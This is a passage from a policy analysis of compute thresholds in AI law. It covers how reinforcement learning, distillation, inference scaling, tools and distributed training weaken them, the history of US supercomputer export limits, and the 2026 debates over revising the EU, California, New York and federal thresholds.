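Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, based a forecast on this comparison in the June 2025 essay series *Foom & Doom*. Byrnes expects large language models to stop short of the most dangerous abilities. He expects researchers to eventually discover a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain, using a fairly simple, general method to work things out for itself. The brain shows that such a method exists and needs little data. Byrnes argues that once researchers understand it, a small group with modest hardware (the "brain in a box in a basement" of the first essay's subtitle) could go very quickly from an unimpressive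 prototype to a superhuman system.

A compute threshold would be almost useless against such a system. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^22 operations costs about $7,000, so a threshold that low would cover a very large number of harmless projects. Barnett also warns that a much more efficient kind of AI could make training thresholds obsolete, but calls the possibility speculative.

In a reply to Byrnes's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research expected a slower transition. New methods usually start out worse than existing ones and improve over years of trial and error, which would give governments some time to notice. The largest companies would probably also copy a promising method early and run it on far more chips than a small group could.

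The comparison with the brain also has a weakness, because a child doesn't start as a blank network. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the brain's structure and instincts. Engineers may need a great deal of compute to find an equally good starting point. That compute could be spread across many experiments rather than one large training run, so a threshold that counts only the final model's training would exclude it. Once someone publishes the design, other developers wouldn't have to repeat the search.

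Nobody has found such a method, despite how much money it would save, and that is a reason to doubt it exists. But the same reasoning would have counted against large language models in 2010. Language models have kept improving since Byrnes wrote, which weakens the claim that they will stop short of dangerous abilities, but not the claim that something more efficient is possible. A regulator who waited for proof of a more efficient method would get it only after somebody had trained the system.

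## How much ability comes from outside the counted training compute

A compute threshold also works only if the counted compute produces most of a model's ability. Even if regulators lowered the threshold every year to keep up with better methods, it would still be a poor measure of models that get much of their ability elsewhere. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Models now also gain ability in other ways.

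Epoch AI published this account in 2025 with writers from Google DeepMind, which trains models that the thresholds cover. They raise three objections to adding up the operations in pretraining and post-training. Some kinds of training can improve a model far more per operation than others. Developers also use compute for work outside both stages, such as training a separate model to grade answers. And a finished model can do more when users give it tools or more time to reason, neither of which changes its training total.

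### Reinforcement learning

Epoch AI's main example is OpenAI's o1. OpenAI probably made it by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning, which likely took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered. Epoch AI thinks that spending the extra training compute on more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. Under a law that counts total training compute, o1's total would be less than 10% higher than GPT-4o's.

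Developers had plenty of room to expand reasoning training. An Epoch AI analysis from May 2025, reported in The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, puts a typical reasoning phase at 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, compared with more than 10^26 for all of Grok 3's training. Reasoning compute was then growing tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, a phase of 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^26 in six to ten months, so growth had to slow once reasoning training used much of the compute budget.

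*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 17% of the total, for one family of language models. Its share of the operations, which the law counts, was probably smaller, because the chips spend much of their time in reinforcement learning generating attempts and run further below their peak speed than in pretraining. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20% of peak speed for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% for pretraining. If the chips ran half as fast in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, 17% of the chip-hours would be only about 9% of the operations.

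The share can be much larger when a company starts from somebody else's model. *Composer*, a product page from the programming-tool maker Cursor, attributes 85% of the compute in the Composer 2.5 model to Cursor's own training. The rest went into Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On a test of programming in several languages, Composer 2.5 scored 79.8%, compared with 80.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a test of command-line work, it scored 69.3%, compared with 82.7% for GPT-5.5. Composer 2.5 is a specialised model, so these scores don't show that it matches the others in other fields, such as biology.

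Current laws count reinforcement learning toward training compute. In the United States, Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning could push a model over the threshold even if pretraining alone did not. In Europe, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider when the modification uses one third of the original model's training compute. If Cursor counts compute the same way, it used more than five times as much as the original developers did.

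Counting every operation equally does not answer Epoch AI's objection. A legislator could give reinforcement learning a higher weight, but nobody knows what the weight should be. It would depend on the model, the task and how much reinforcement learning the model had already had.

### Distillation and borrowed work

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Meta used its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, to train the smaller ones. Developers like distillation because small models are cheaper to run, so they would use it even if no law set a compute threshold.

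The compute behind a student model includes its own training, the teacher's training and the teacher's generation of the outputs. The Commission's guidelines count the student's training and the generation of training data that isn't publicly accessible, including data the developer discards, but they exempt the teacher's training. The exemption is easy to defend, because without it a small model that runs on a phone could be presumed to pose systemic risk just because its teacher was large. But if a student keeps most of its teacher's dangerous abilities, its counted compute is a poor measure of them, and the Commission would have to designate the model individually.

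New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the act's main threshold. The clause could therefore have covered some fairly small models while exempting cheap experiments. Legislators removed it in March 2026 when they aligned the act with California's SB 53, which doesn't mention distillation. SB 53 counts compute used for modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but a student is usually a new model, so the teacher's compute doesn't clearly count.

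Using models to create training material raises similar questions. Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on text that GPT-4o wrote, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI calls phi-4 an extreme case. The EU counts the compute used to generate training data if the data is private. Biden's order didn't count it, and SB 53 doesn't address it. Moonshot also used models to create practice environments for Kimi K2, including tasks, tools and grading rules, and it's unclear how much of that work should count toward the model's training compute.

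Developers also train reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers partly credited a reward model for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Commission does not require providers to count the compute used to train reward models.

### Ord's argument about inference

A model's training total stays the same however long the model reasons about a question. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. Earlier research had found that using ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as using three to ten times as much pretraining compute. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb:

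effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10,000 times the usual inference compute is four orders of magnitude more. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets that much, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10^27. The lowest and highest figures from the earlier research would give 10^26 and 10^28. Even the lowest result is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and equal to the American threshold, although the model's training compute is below both.

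The rule works only while more inference keeps helping, and Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau after which extra compute adds nothing. For instance, a model that lacks the knowledge to solve a problem may still fail after a million attempts. Raising the plateau takes substantial research, so a thief or hobbyist can't get a much better model just by buying more chips. But OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, and Ord expected the plateau to keep rising.

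Extra inference helps most with problems that take people a long time and have checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics. Even there, a user may not gain much from a higher effort setting. On Cursor's own programming test, Opus 4.7 scored 61.6% at its default effort and 64.8% at maximum, and GPT-5.5 went from 59.2% to 64.3%. These settings don't measure how much compute each model used, but the gains are far smaller than the jump from GPT-4o to o1, which also involved new training.

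*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed existing threshold regimes and found that none ties a duty to inference. SB 53's definition also covers only training. The EU act's explanatory text refers to methods for improving a model "prior to deployment", which would make it hard to include anything done after deployment.

Adding inference to the total would also change what the law regulates. Ord observes that thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, whereas the amount of inference depends on how somebody uses the model. A model might fall under the law only when a customer asks it to spend a week on a chemistry problem. Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models that developers have trained to benefit from a lot of inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear. Most leading models now reason at length, so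 the lower threshold would apply to nearly all of them, along with many weaker reasoning models.

Regulators could instead supervise the companies that run models. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen. None works adequately against a government that runs a model itself and wants to hide what it is doing. Watching individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than measuring a training run does.

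If a model needs 100 times as much inference compute for each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies at once, and stolen weights are less useful to a thief who has few chips. So if a threshold misses such a model, fewer people could use it to cause harm than if it missed an equally able model that needs less compute to run.

Developers can also turn inference into training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which played thousands of games against itself, searching through many possible moves before each turn. DeepMind then trained the program's neural network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, so that it played better without searching. Each repetition of this cycle made the network stronger. Training a language model this way would add to the training compute counted by law, since both California and the EU count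 reinforcement learning, but Ord warns that the model's abilities might grow much faster than that total.

### Two similar models on opposite sides of a threshold

In a hypothetical comparison, Model A is large and gives short answers, while Model B is smaller and writes ten times as many tokens before answering. By Ord's rule, ten times the inference is equivalent to about five times (10^0.7) the pretraining compute.

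| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 500 billion | 250 billion |
| Training tokens | 50 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Inference compute per answer | 10^15 FLOP | 5 × 10^15 FLOP |
| Training compute that would give the same ability with short answers | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Frontier model in California | Yes | No |
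| Presumed systemic risk in the EU | Yes | Yes |

The two models would perform about equally well, but only A's developer would have duties for its model under SB 53. European law treats them alike because both exceed its lower threshold of 10^25, though two smaller models could fall on opposite sides of that threshold in the same way.

B took 1.2 × 10^26 fewer operations to train than A, but each of its answers takes 4 × 10^15 more. After each model has given 30 billion answers, their total compute is equal. A company with few customers might prefer B for that reason alone, while a company with a billion users would probably want A.

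The equality also depends on the task and on how much the extra inference is worth. If ten times the inference were worth only a factor of three, B would perform like a model trained with about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat worse than A. B might never catch up on a question that depends on remembering an obscure fact, but it could do better than A on a long proof. A single number for "ability" hides these differences, which matter to a regulator worried about one particular danger.

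### Tools and surrounding software

A language model on its own can only produce output. Developers connect it to tools that let it run code, search the web and keep notes, and with them it can finish work that it can't do alone. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, which turns Anthropic's general models into much stronger programming assistants, and reports that o3 scored significantly higher with tools than without. Connecting a tool takes almost no compute, so lowering a compute threshold wouldn't help regulators notice it.

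California came closer to recognising this in SB 1047 than in SB 53. An Assembly analysis of SB 1047 describes a definition of "post-training modification" that included giving a model access to tools or data and combining it with other software. SB 53 counts only the computing power used for "material modifications". Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions software mainly to limit responsibility, excluding harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm" (AGORA).

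A model's ability can be hard to separate from that of the software around it. Cursor trained its model with reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own programming environment, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The law counts the compute used for that training, but the resulting skill depends partly on the environment. A tester who ran the model without that environment could easily underestimate what customers can do with the model.

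In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025), who works at the same Oxford institute as Ord, sees a related problem in the EU act's wording. The act's rules for general-purpose AI apply to a "model", but more of the risk may come from systems and agents built around one. Caputo also thought the act's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be read very broadly to cover reasoning models. Six months later, the Commission's guidelines extended it to private training data, but not to inference or tools.

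### Training spread over many sites

Spreading a training run across several data centres doesn't necessarily make the model better, and it doesn't change the total compute counted by law. Operations run in Texas and Iowa both count towards SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. But outsiders may no longer be able to check the total by watching one large building.

Biden's executive order also set a threshold for computing facilities, at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a facility would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Such rules help a government find large runs that a developer hasn't declared, but they work best when each run happens in one place. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from autumn 2024, warned that a government could fail to see a run's full scale if it were split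 across several facilities. It raised the same concern about proposals to make data centres identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a large model.

Large companies have ordinary reasons to spread training across sites, especially the difficulty of getting enough electricity at one site. But the chips must keep exchanging updates to the weights, and signals take time to travel between cities. According to the essay, millions of home computers are unlikely ever to train a frontier model together, and it is unclear whether developers could combine facilities with different owners or different chips. Inference is much easier to spread, because separate sites can answer separate questions without coordinating. Ord therefore expects data-centre monitoring to become less informative if more of the growth in computing goes into inference.

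### Why large training runs may still matter

Defenders of thresholds reply that these methods need a strong model to start from. The best recent evidence comes from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With a small budget, a model of 20 million parameters did best when only 5% went to reinforcement learning. Starting reinforcement learning earlier didn't make up for the weaker starting model. With larger budgets, the best share rose to 32%. For larger models, more reinforcement learning barely changed how often at least one of sixteen attempts succeeded, and more pretraining could be the better use of the compute.

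These models were tiny by commercial standards, but Cursor saw something similar at a much larger scale. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning. Ord's plateau also supports the defenders, since a weak model can't make good use of unlimited time to think.

However, a strong starting model can come from a training run below the legal threshold, and the company that improves it doesn't have to be the one that trained it. Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, accounted for only 15% of the compute in Composer 2.5. The defenders' reply shows that extra inference alone won't easily turn small models into frontier models, but it doesn't show where between 10^24 and 10^26 a model becomes strong enough to matter.

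Their other reply is that the companies with the most chips will stay ahead whichever method works best, because they can pretrain a large model, give it more reinforcement learning, distil it and run it for longer. Despite its objections, Epoch AI also expects frontier abilities to keep appearing "at the top of compute spend", and it still sees a use for training compute as a first filter.

Caputo was less confident that the leaders would remain few. If pretraining ran short of data or money, several companies could reach the same "pretraining frontier" and then compete through different methods, which would give regulators more companies to watch. Pretraining has since grown beyond the level at which it seemed stuck in January 2025. Chips are also less concentrated than people often assume. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's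 operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest was available for other work, though perhaps no single outsider had enough to train a frontier model, and the leaders' share may grow.

Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models fits the defenders' claim about companies better than their claim about models. Anthropic is one of the biggest users of AI chips, but a list of training runs above 10^26 operations would leave out most of the models it released that year.

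## Whether lawmakers can revise thresholds in time

Developers need less compute each year for a given ability, and a growing share of a model's ability comes from work that the thresholds don't count. A compute threshold therefore stays useful only if someone keeps revising it. The United States tried this with its export limits on fast computers, which it set from 1992 in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials raised the limit seven times in ten years and abandoned the unit in 2006.

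### The export limits on fast computers

An exporter needed a licence to sell a computer above the limit, because foreign governments could use such machines to simulate nuclear tests or coordinate forces in battle. The table gives the limits that McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) compiled for Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. From 1995 the limit depended on the destination, and the later rows are for countries such as China, Russia and India, where the US government saw a risk of weapons proliferation.

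| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports in general |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers |

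The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Officials had little choice but to raise it, because most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many of them would have needed a licence under the 1995 limit.

Congress slowed the revisions with a November 1997 law that required the President to justify a higher notification level in a report to Congress and then wait six months. The waiting period for the July 1999 increase ended on 1 February 2000, and on the same day the Clinton administration announced the next increase. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

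Officials also forgot to update some of the limits. While they raised the main limit, they "repeatedly overlooked" a limit of 500 MTOPS in a section of the export regulations on licence applications, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department's export-control office, later admitted. The general limit for most other countries stayed at 28,000 MTOPS until December 2003, according to the bureau's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

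The computers permitted under a higher limit were just as useful for designing weapons as before. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, about a quarter of the power of a mass-produced multiprocessor chip in 2001. Congress's audit agency, the GAO, complained in 2000 that the administration was raising the limit because fast computers had become easy to buy, without working out which military uses it wanted to prevent. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO called for a more thorough analysis of the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. IT World Canada reported that GAO found the administration had relied too heavily on evidence from computer industry associations. The industry had the best information about what was on sale, but it also had an interest in selling more.

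It was still sensible to consider availability, since a licence rule achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine from Japan. But a machine's availability doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Regulators who raise an AI threshold because too many models exceed it will have the same problem, since the number of models doesn't show whether they are dangerous either.

### Clusters and the end of MTOPS

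In 1992 a supercomputer was a single large machine that customs officers could inspect. During the 1990s engineers learned to link many ordinary computers to work on one problem. Suppose computers above 7,000 MTOPS need an export licence, and a laboratory buys ten machines of 3,000 MTOPS each. None needs a licence, but together they have a theoretical total of 30,000 MTOPS. Their actual performance depends on the network and on how well the problem can be divided, so clusters were good substitutes for supercomputers in only some military work. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers were already clustering smaller American machines.

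A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export control. By 2001 the GAO, the Defense Science Board and the think tank CSIS had all called for abolishing it. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard was available, but the 1997 law obliged him to keep them. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law's requirements. Defenders of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure was better than none, and nobody had agreed on a replacement. Counting processors, for instance, would have required a definition of "processor" that the industry didn't have.

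The replacement finally took effect in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that MTOPS treated cheap commodity systems as equal to specialised supercomputers. The old formula also included arithmetic on short numbers, which ordinary chips had begun doing for video and sound, and this overstated their scientific power by up to a factor of two. The new measure counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits and multiplies it by a weight:

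adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

The rule multiplied a computer's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 if it used vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it didn't. Computers that scored above 0.75 needed a licence. At 2 trillion operations per second, a vector machine scored 1.8 and a cluster of ordinary processors scored 0.6, so only the vector machine needed a licence. Officials had accepted that they couldn't control clusters, some of which China had already built, and narrowed the rule to machines they could control.

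The change came eleven years after the 1995 study. Training-compute thresholds avoid the problem with clusters because they count a run's total operations. But distillation and long reasoning create a similar problem, since either can give a developer the restricted ability without crossing the limit. The history suggests that officials can keep raising a number for years after the unit has stopped measuring what they care about, partly because changing the number is much easier than changing the unit.

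### The AI chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The Commerce Department changed a metric much faster when it restricted AI chips. Its October 2022 rule covered chips that had both a high rate of arithmetic and a link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The rule included link speed because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the restricted A100 but had a link of only 400 gigabytes per second.

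In October 2023 the department removed the link test. It kept the arithmetic test, under the name total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The A800 has the same score, so it was restricted too. The department also added a test of performance per square millimetre of chip, to stop manufacturers from dividing a powerful chip into several smaller ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which did much less arithmetic but had plenty of fast memory, which matters a great deal for running models (inference). The rule mainly targeted training, just as developers were shifting more of their compute to inference.

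This fix took one year, largely because the department could rewrite the rule without asking Congress. It also reversed the 2006 decision to use a 64-bit measure. Counting operations on shorter numbers had distorted the measurement of scientific computing, but AI chips do most of their work on such numbers, so a 64-bit measure would badly underrate an A100. Agency staff had to know this and then follow Nvidia's new designs.

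### Who can change the AI thresholds

The AI laws give this job to very different bodies.

| Law | Who can change the threshold | Procedure | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Delegated act, unless Parliament or the member states object within three months | No change |
| California, SB 53 | Legislature | Yearly recommendation from the Department of Technology, then a new statute | First report due by 1 January 2027 |
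| New York, RAISE Act | Legislature | New statute | New definition in March 2026, same number |

The European Commission has the strongest formal power to revise thresholds. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires it to amend them by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend that period by another three, but this should still be much quicker than amending the Act itself.

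The Commission can update the threshold, but it has to choose to do so. In April 2026, four months before it could start fining providers, it had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi described the issue as a test of how adaptable rules fit with legal predictability. Raising the threshold might have frustrated providers that had spent a year preparing for systemic-risk duties that no longer applied to them, and lowering it would have given newly covered providers little time to prepare.

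People also disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. The Commission's science service had published the advice to raise it, but better algorithms, the first reason for changes listed in Article 51(3), are an argument for lowering it. An official could cite the article to support either change, or waiting. The Commission has been more willing to reinterpret which compute counts than to change the threshold. Its 2025 guidelines on this needed no delegated act.

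California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to report every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it does not guarantee that the definitions will change. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on advance notice and simplicity and tolerably on verification, while capability tests do badly on advance notice. These criteria therefore make it hard for the department to recommend a measure very different from compute, unless it turns to company spending.

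The statute also says the department's definition should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", a standard based on how models rank against each other rather than how dangerous they are. Keeping up with the frontier would normally mean raising the threshold, but some of Anthropic's frontier models in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so it could now mean lowering it.

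The California Department of Technology stopped accepting public comments for its first report on 1 June 2026. Anthropic disclosed its training compute six months later. The department may follow the news, but if it relied on the comments, its first recommendation would already be out of date when published. As of August, the report was not in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. A statute passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. In the year between the report and the new law, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of three to ten, if the planning range from the earlier estimates holds.

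*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, expects California's early choices, including which companies the law covers, to shape the state's approach for years. It also treats the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policies. A misplaced threshold therefore does more harm than it appears to, because the state collects no safety frameworks or model reports from developers whose models all fall below it.

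New York's legislators showed that a statute can change quickly when they replaced the RAISE Act's definition of a frontier model about three months after the governor signed the act. Besides the clause on distilled models, they removed a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the requirement would have excluded a model just over the threshold, and more models as chips got cheaper.

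But the legislators were copying California, and Illinois then matched both states. Having the same threshold is convenient for developers and gives each state a reason not to change its own alone. California's statute also directs the department to align with a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes. If Congress chooses a number, the states could adopt it without much further thought.

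### How many models will cross each line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates how many models will exceed each threshold if lawmakers leave the thresholds unchanged. It projects the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of a run, and assumes that the compute of other developers' runs will be distributed below the largest roughly as it has been since 2010. In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year.

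| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP, 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP, 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, released in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |

Raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 would delay the first models to exceed it by only about a year, and more than 100 models would still exceed it by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that governments will need either more regulators or a threshold that rises over time. In the median scenario, a regulator who monitored only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would have 11 new ones to examine in 2030 (last row of the table).

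The projections don't account for better algorithms, and they count a base model and its later versions as one model. So far they look high. In May 2026, three models were known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, whereas the median scenario had ten by the start of that year. Developers may be hiding large training runs, or, like Anthropic, they may be getting good models from smaller runs.

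Regulators need developers' own compute figures to decide whether a threshold still works, because outside counts of the models above it are estimates. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, but it marks ten of them as speculative, and another 22 might also reach that level. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while the count that CSIS cited a year later puts it above 10^26. When a developer publishes nothing, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores. In a check against models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also assumes that the developer is about as efficient as others, so it overestimates the compute of an unusually efficient one.

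### The federal dispute of late 2026

Congress has no frontier AI law yet, but it has several drafts. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, uses California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes 10^25, and only for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also wants officials to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds. According to the report, Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less compute over time.

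In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks responded the next day in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the objection in late November.

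Sacks would rather have no such threshold. In September he had argued for product liability instead of an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also has an interest in the matter, because he co-founded Craft Ventures, an investment firm that backs start-ups, the companies he wants to keep outside the law.

His objection is correct if the law uses only a threshold of 10^25, which many start-ups could afford to cross. It is much weaker if the law keeps the company tests in Anthropic's June proposal, because a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a small research budget would then have no duties, whatever it trained. The "eventually" in his objection is harder to answer. A programming-tool company that reached $500 million in AI revenue and heavily retrained somebody else's open model would have the duties of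 a frontier laboratory. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the company's model can do, which neither revenue nor training compute measures.

Anthropic could both gain and lose from the lower figure. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that the company is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A leading company can benefit from rules that its rivals must also follow, especially if the rules have fixed costs. But the lower figure would also cover more of Anthropic's own models, so the choice of that figure is hard to explain as simple self-protection.

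The safety advocates who criticized Anthropic's leaked draft bill mostly wanted stronger powers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic soon promised to revise it. A low threshold does little for safety if the duties that apply above it are weak, so a company that offers a lower threshold may be giving up less than it seems.

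When a law also has criteria for which companies it covers, the choice between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 mainly decides which models from a few rich developers it regulates. The lower threshold is therefore less burdensome than Sacks suggests. It is also more useful than it was a year ago, because some frontier models now fall between the two.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Legislators could avoid some of these arguments by writing the adjustment into the law. The Biden administration tried this in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an export-control rule that covered model weights as well as chips. It would have required a licence to send the weights of a closed model to most countries if the model's training had used at least 10^26 operations. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public and any closed model less powerful than the best of those, since restricting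 its export would achieve little when anyone could download a better model.

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. If officials compare models by training compute, export restrictions would stop applying that day to every closed model below that figure, without a new rule. In practice, the threshold stayed at its starting value of 10^26 because the largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, had used about 3.8 × 10^25. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the export rule.

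The drafters accepted that the mechanism could only loosen the controls, and that a foreign company could loosen them by publishing a strong model. The mechanism also needed a fair way to compare open and closed models. DeepSeek's open models were far more capable than their compute suggested, so comparing models by compute would have kept controls on closed models that were no better than DeepSeek's. Comparing them by ability would have avoided this, but officials would have had to test the best open model and every closed model near it.

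Another approach is to adjust for efficiency, most simply by dividing the threshold by a fixed number every year, but researchers don't know which number is right. After three years, dividing by 3 each year would leave a threshold about 37 times higher than dividing by 10.

A more precise version adjusts each model's compute instead:

adjusted compute = actual compute × efficiency compared with a reference method

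A developer that uses 2 × 10^25 operations and gets eight times as much from each one as the reference method does would have an adjusted figure of 1.6 × 10^26 and cross a threshold of 10^26. This version would account for the large differences in efficiency between developers. But only the developer can easily measure its efficiency, by training small models with the old and new methods, and it benefits from reporting a low number. The result also depends on the size of the test models, as the experiments on the LSTM and the transformer showed.

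A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would rise about 97-fold in three years at the growth rate Epoch AI projects, while one adjusted for efficiency would fall at least 27-fold. A legislature needs the first kind to keep watching the leading developers and the second to keep covering a particular danger.

| Threshold | It moves when | Direction | Somebody must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
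| A tenth of the largest run | The leader trains a bigger model | Up | The compute of the largest run, even if secret |
| Diffusion Rule | Somebody publishes a stronger open model | Up | How the best open model compares with closed ones |
| Yearly efficiency cut | A year passes | Down | The industry's average rate of progress |
| Adjusted compute | A developer improves its methods | Down, in effect | Each developer's efficiency |

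California's criteria are a good test of these designs. A yearly cut is simple and developers know it in advance, but it will probably be wrong by a large factor within a few years. Adjusted compute is closer to what matters, but outsiders could hardly verify it. A developer planning a training run can't know a threshold in advance if it depends on rivals' secret training or on an open model released next month, although a law could fix the figure once a year to give some notice. All four designs need information that developers hold and mostly don't publish, so a self-adjusting threshold would need a rule requiring developers to report it.

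## Reports on training runs and research compute

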